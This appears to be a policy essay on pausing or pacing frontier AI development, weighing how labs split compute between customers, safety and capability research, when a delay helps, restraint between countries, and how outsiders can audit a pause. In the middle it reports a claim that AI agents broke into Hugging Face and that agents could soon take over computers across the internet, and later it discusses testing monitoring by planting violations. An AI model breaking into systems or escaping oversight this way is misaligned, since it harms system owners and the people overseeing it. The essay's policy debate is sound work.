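Under the AI Futures Project's stricter proposal, labs would use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. That would discourage them from hiding capability work there and let every other developer use the safety results.

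Gan compares taking extra compute for safety from serving customers with taking it from capability research. If chips from a finished research program could serve customers immediately, delaying the program hurts customers a lot, so taking the compute from customers at the start usually does less harm. Capability research is the better source if those chips would suit customers poorly, or if research takes up more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan cites a frontier lab whose 2026 accounts show it spent no more than 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers. On those figures, the extra safety compute should come from capability research, as Larsen and Dean propose.

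### When to delay, and for how long

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a rich source of insight, and believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to slow development without stopping it.

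He changed his mind about the pace in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents could take over computers across the entire internet. If he is right, a lab that waits much longer may slow down too late.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by many years of slower development. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Part of the disagreement could be about how high the risk is to begin with and how low it has to go. If each year of safety work halves the risk, reducing it from 20 to 5 percent takes two years, but going from 75 to 1 percent takes more than six.

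Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that slowing down isn't enough. He compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of models lead to superintelligence, a 14-day wait for each adds up to only 12 weeks. Some supporters of pacing want something much milder than he does. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the employees' open letter, says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

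Leicht argues that it would be a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position, a criticism that applies to both early and late pauses. The objection is strong against a pause that gives up a country's lead without producing lasting safeguards, but weaker against a slowdown that moves compute to safety while keeping the country ahead.

Carlsmith supports restraint but doubts that one developer can achieve enough of it alone. A leading lab can slow down, but only for as long as its lead lasts. It could also drop out of the race and publish safety research, though the remaining labs would still pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

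He is more optimistic about regulation that slows every company within a country. He considers restraint between countries the hardest case, but points out that each country may prefer to wait if the other does. Suppose a country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Time spent developing ways to verify that others are waiting could therefore make a longer delay possible later.

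The case for saving the delay until models are more useful has weakened since 2023. Chen and colleagues' agents can already reduce some measurable failures, and security work and inspection systems don't need stronger models. Later models might be much better at the research TASTE covers, which is a reason to save some of the delay for them. Carlsmith's advice to prepare the ability to stop before anyone needs it makes sense whether the delay is used now or saved, as long as preparing doesn't become an excuse for never stopping.

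### Signs of a productive delay

Outsiders can check whether a lab moves compute and staff to safety work only if they know how much of each it used there before. A lab's promise to do so is poor evidence that it will. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised compute. With audited figures, outsiders would have seen the shortfall much earlier.

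A lab should publish its conditions for restarting before the delay begins, including the tests, the passing scores and who makes the decision. If it writes them afterwards, it can choose a standard it has already met.

Outsiders should then test the results. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from their agents, and evaluators could likewise keep a test hidden from labs. They could also plant violations to see whether the monitoring catches them, and repeat the tests on the next model to see whether a method still works. Evaluators need the right to publish a failure even if the lab wants to keep it private.

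The last check has to come months after training resumes. By then, a lab may have sent its safety staff back to their old jobs, exempted some training runs from monitoring or dropped a slow test. Suppose it raises the share of research compute it uses for safety from 6 to 18 percent for a six-week pause, then returns to 6 percent. A lab that never pauses but permanently raises its share from 6 to 8 percent will have done as much extra safety work after 36 weeks, even if its total compute doesn't grow.
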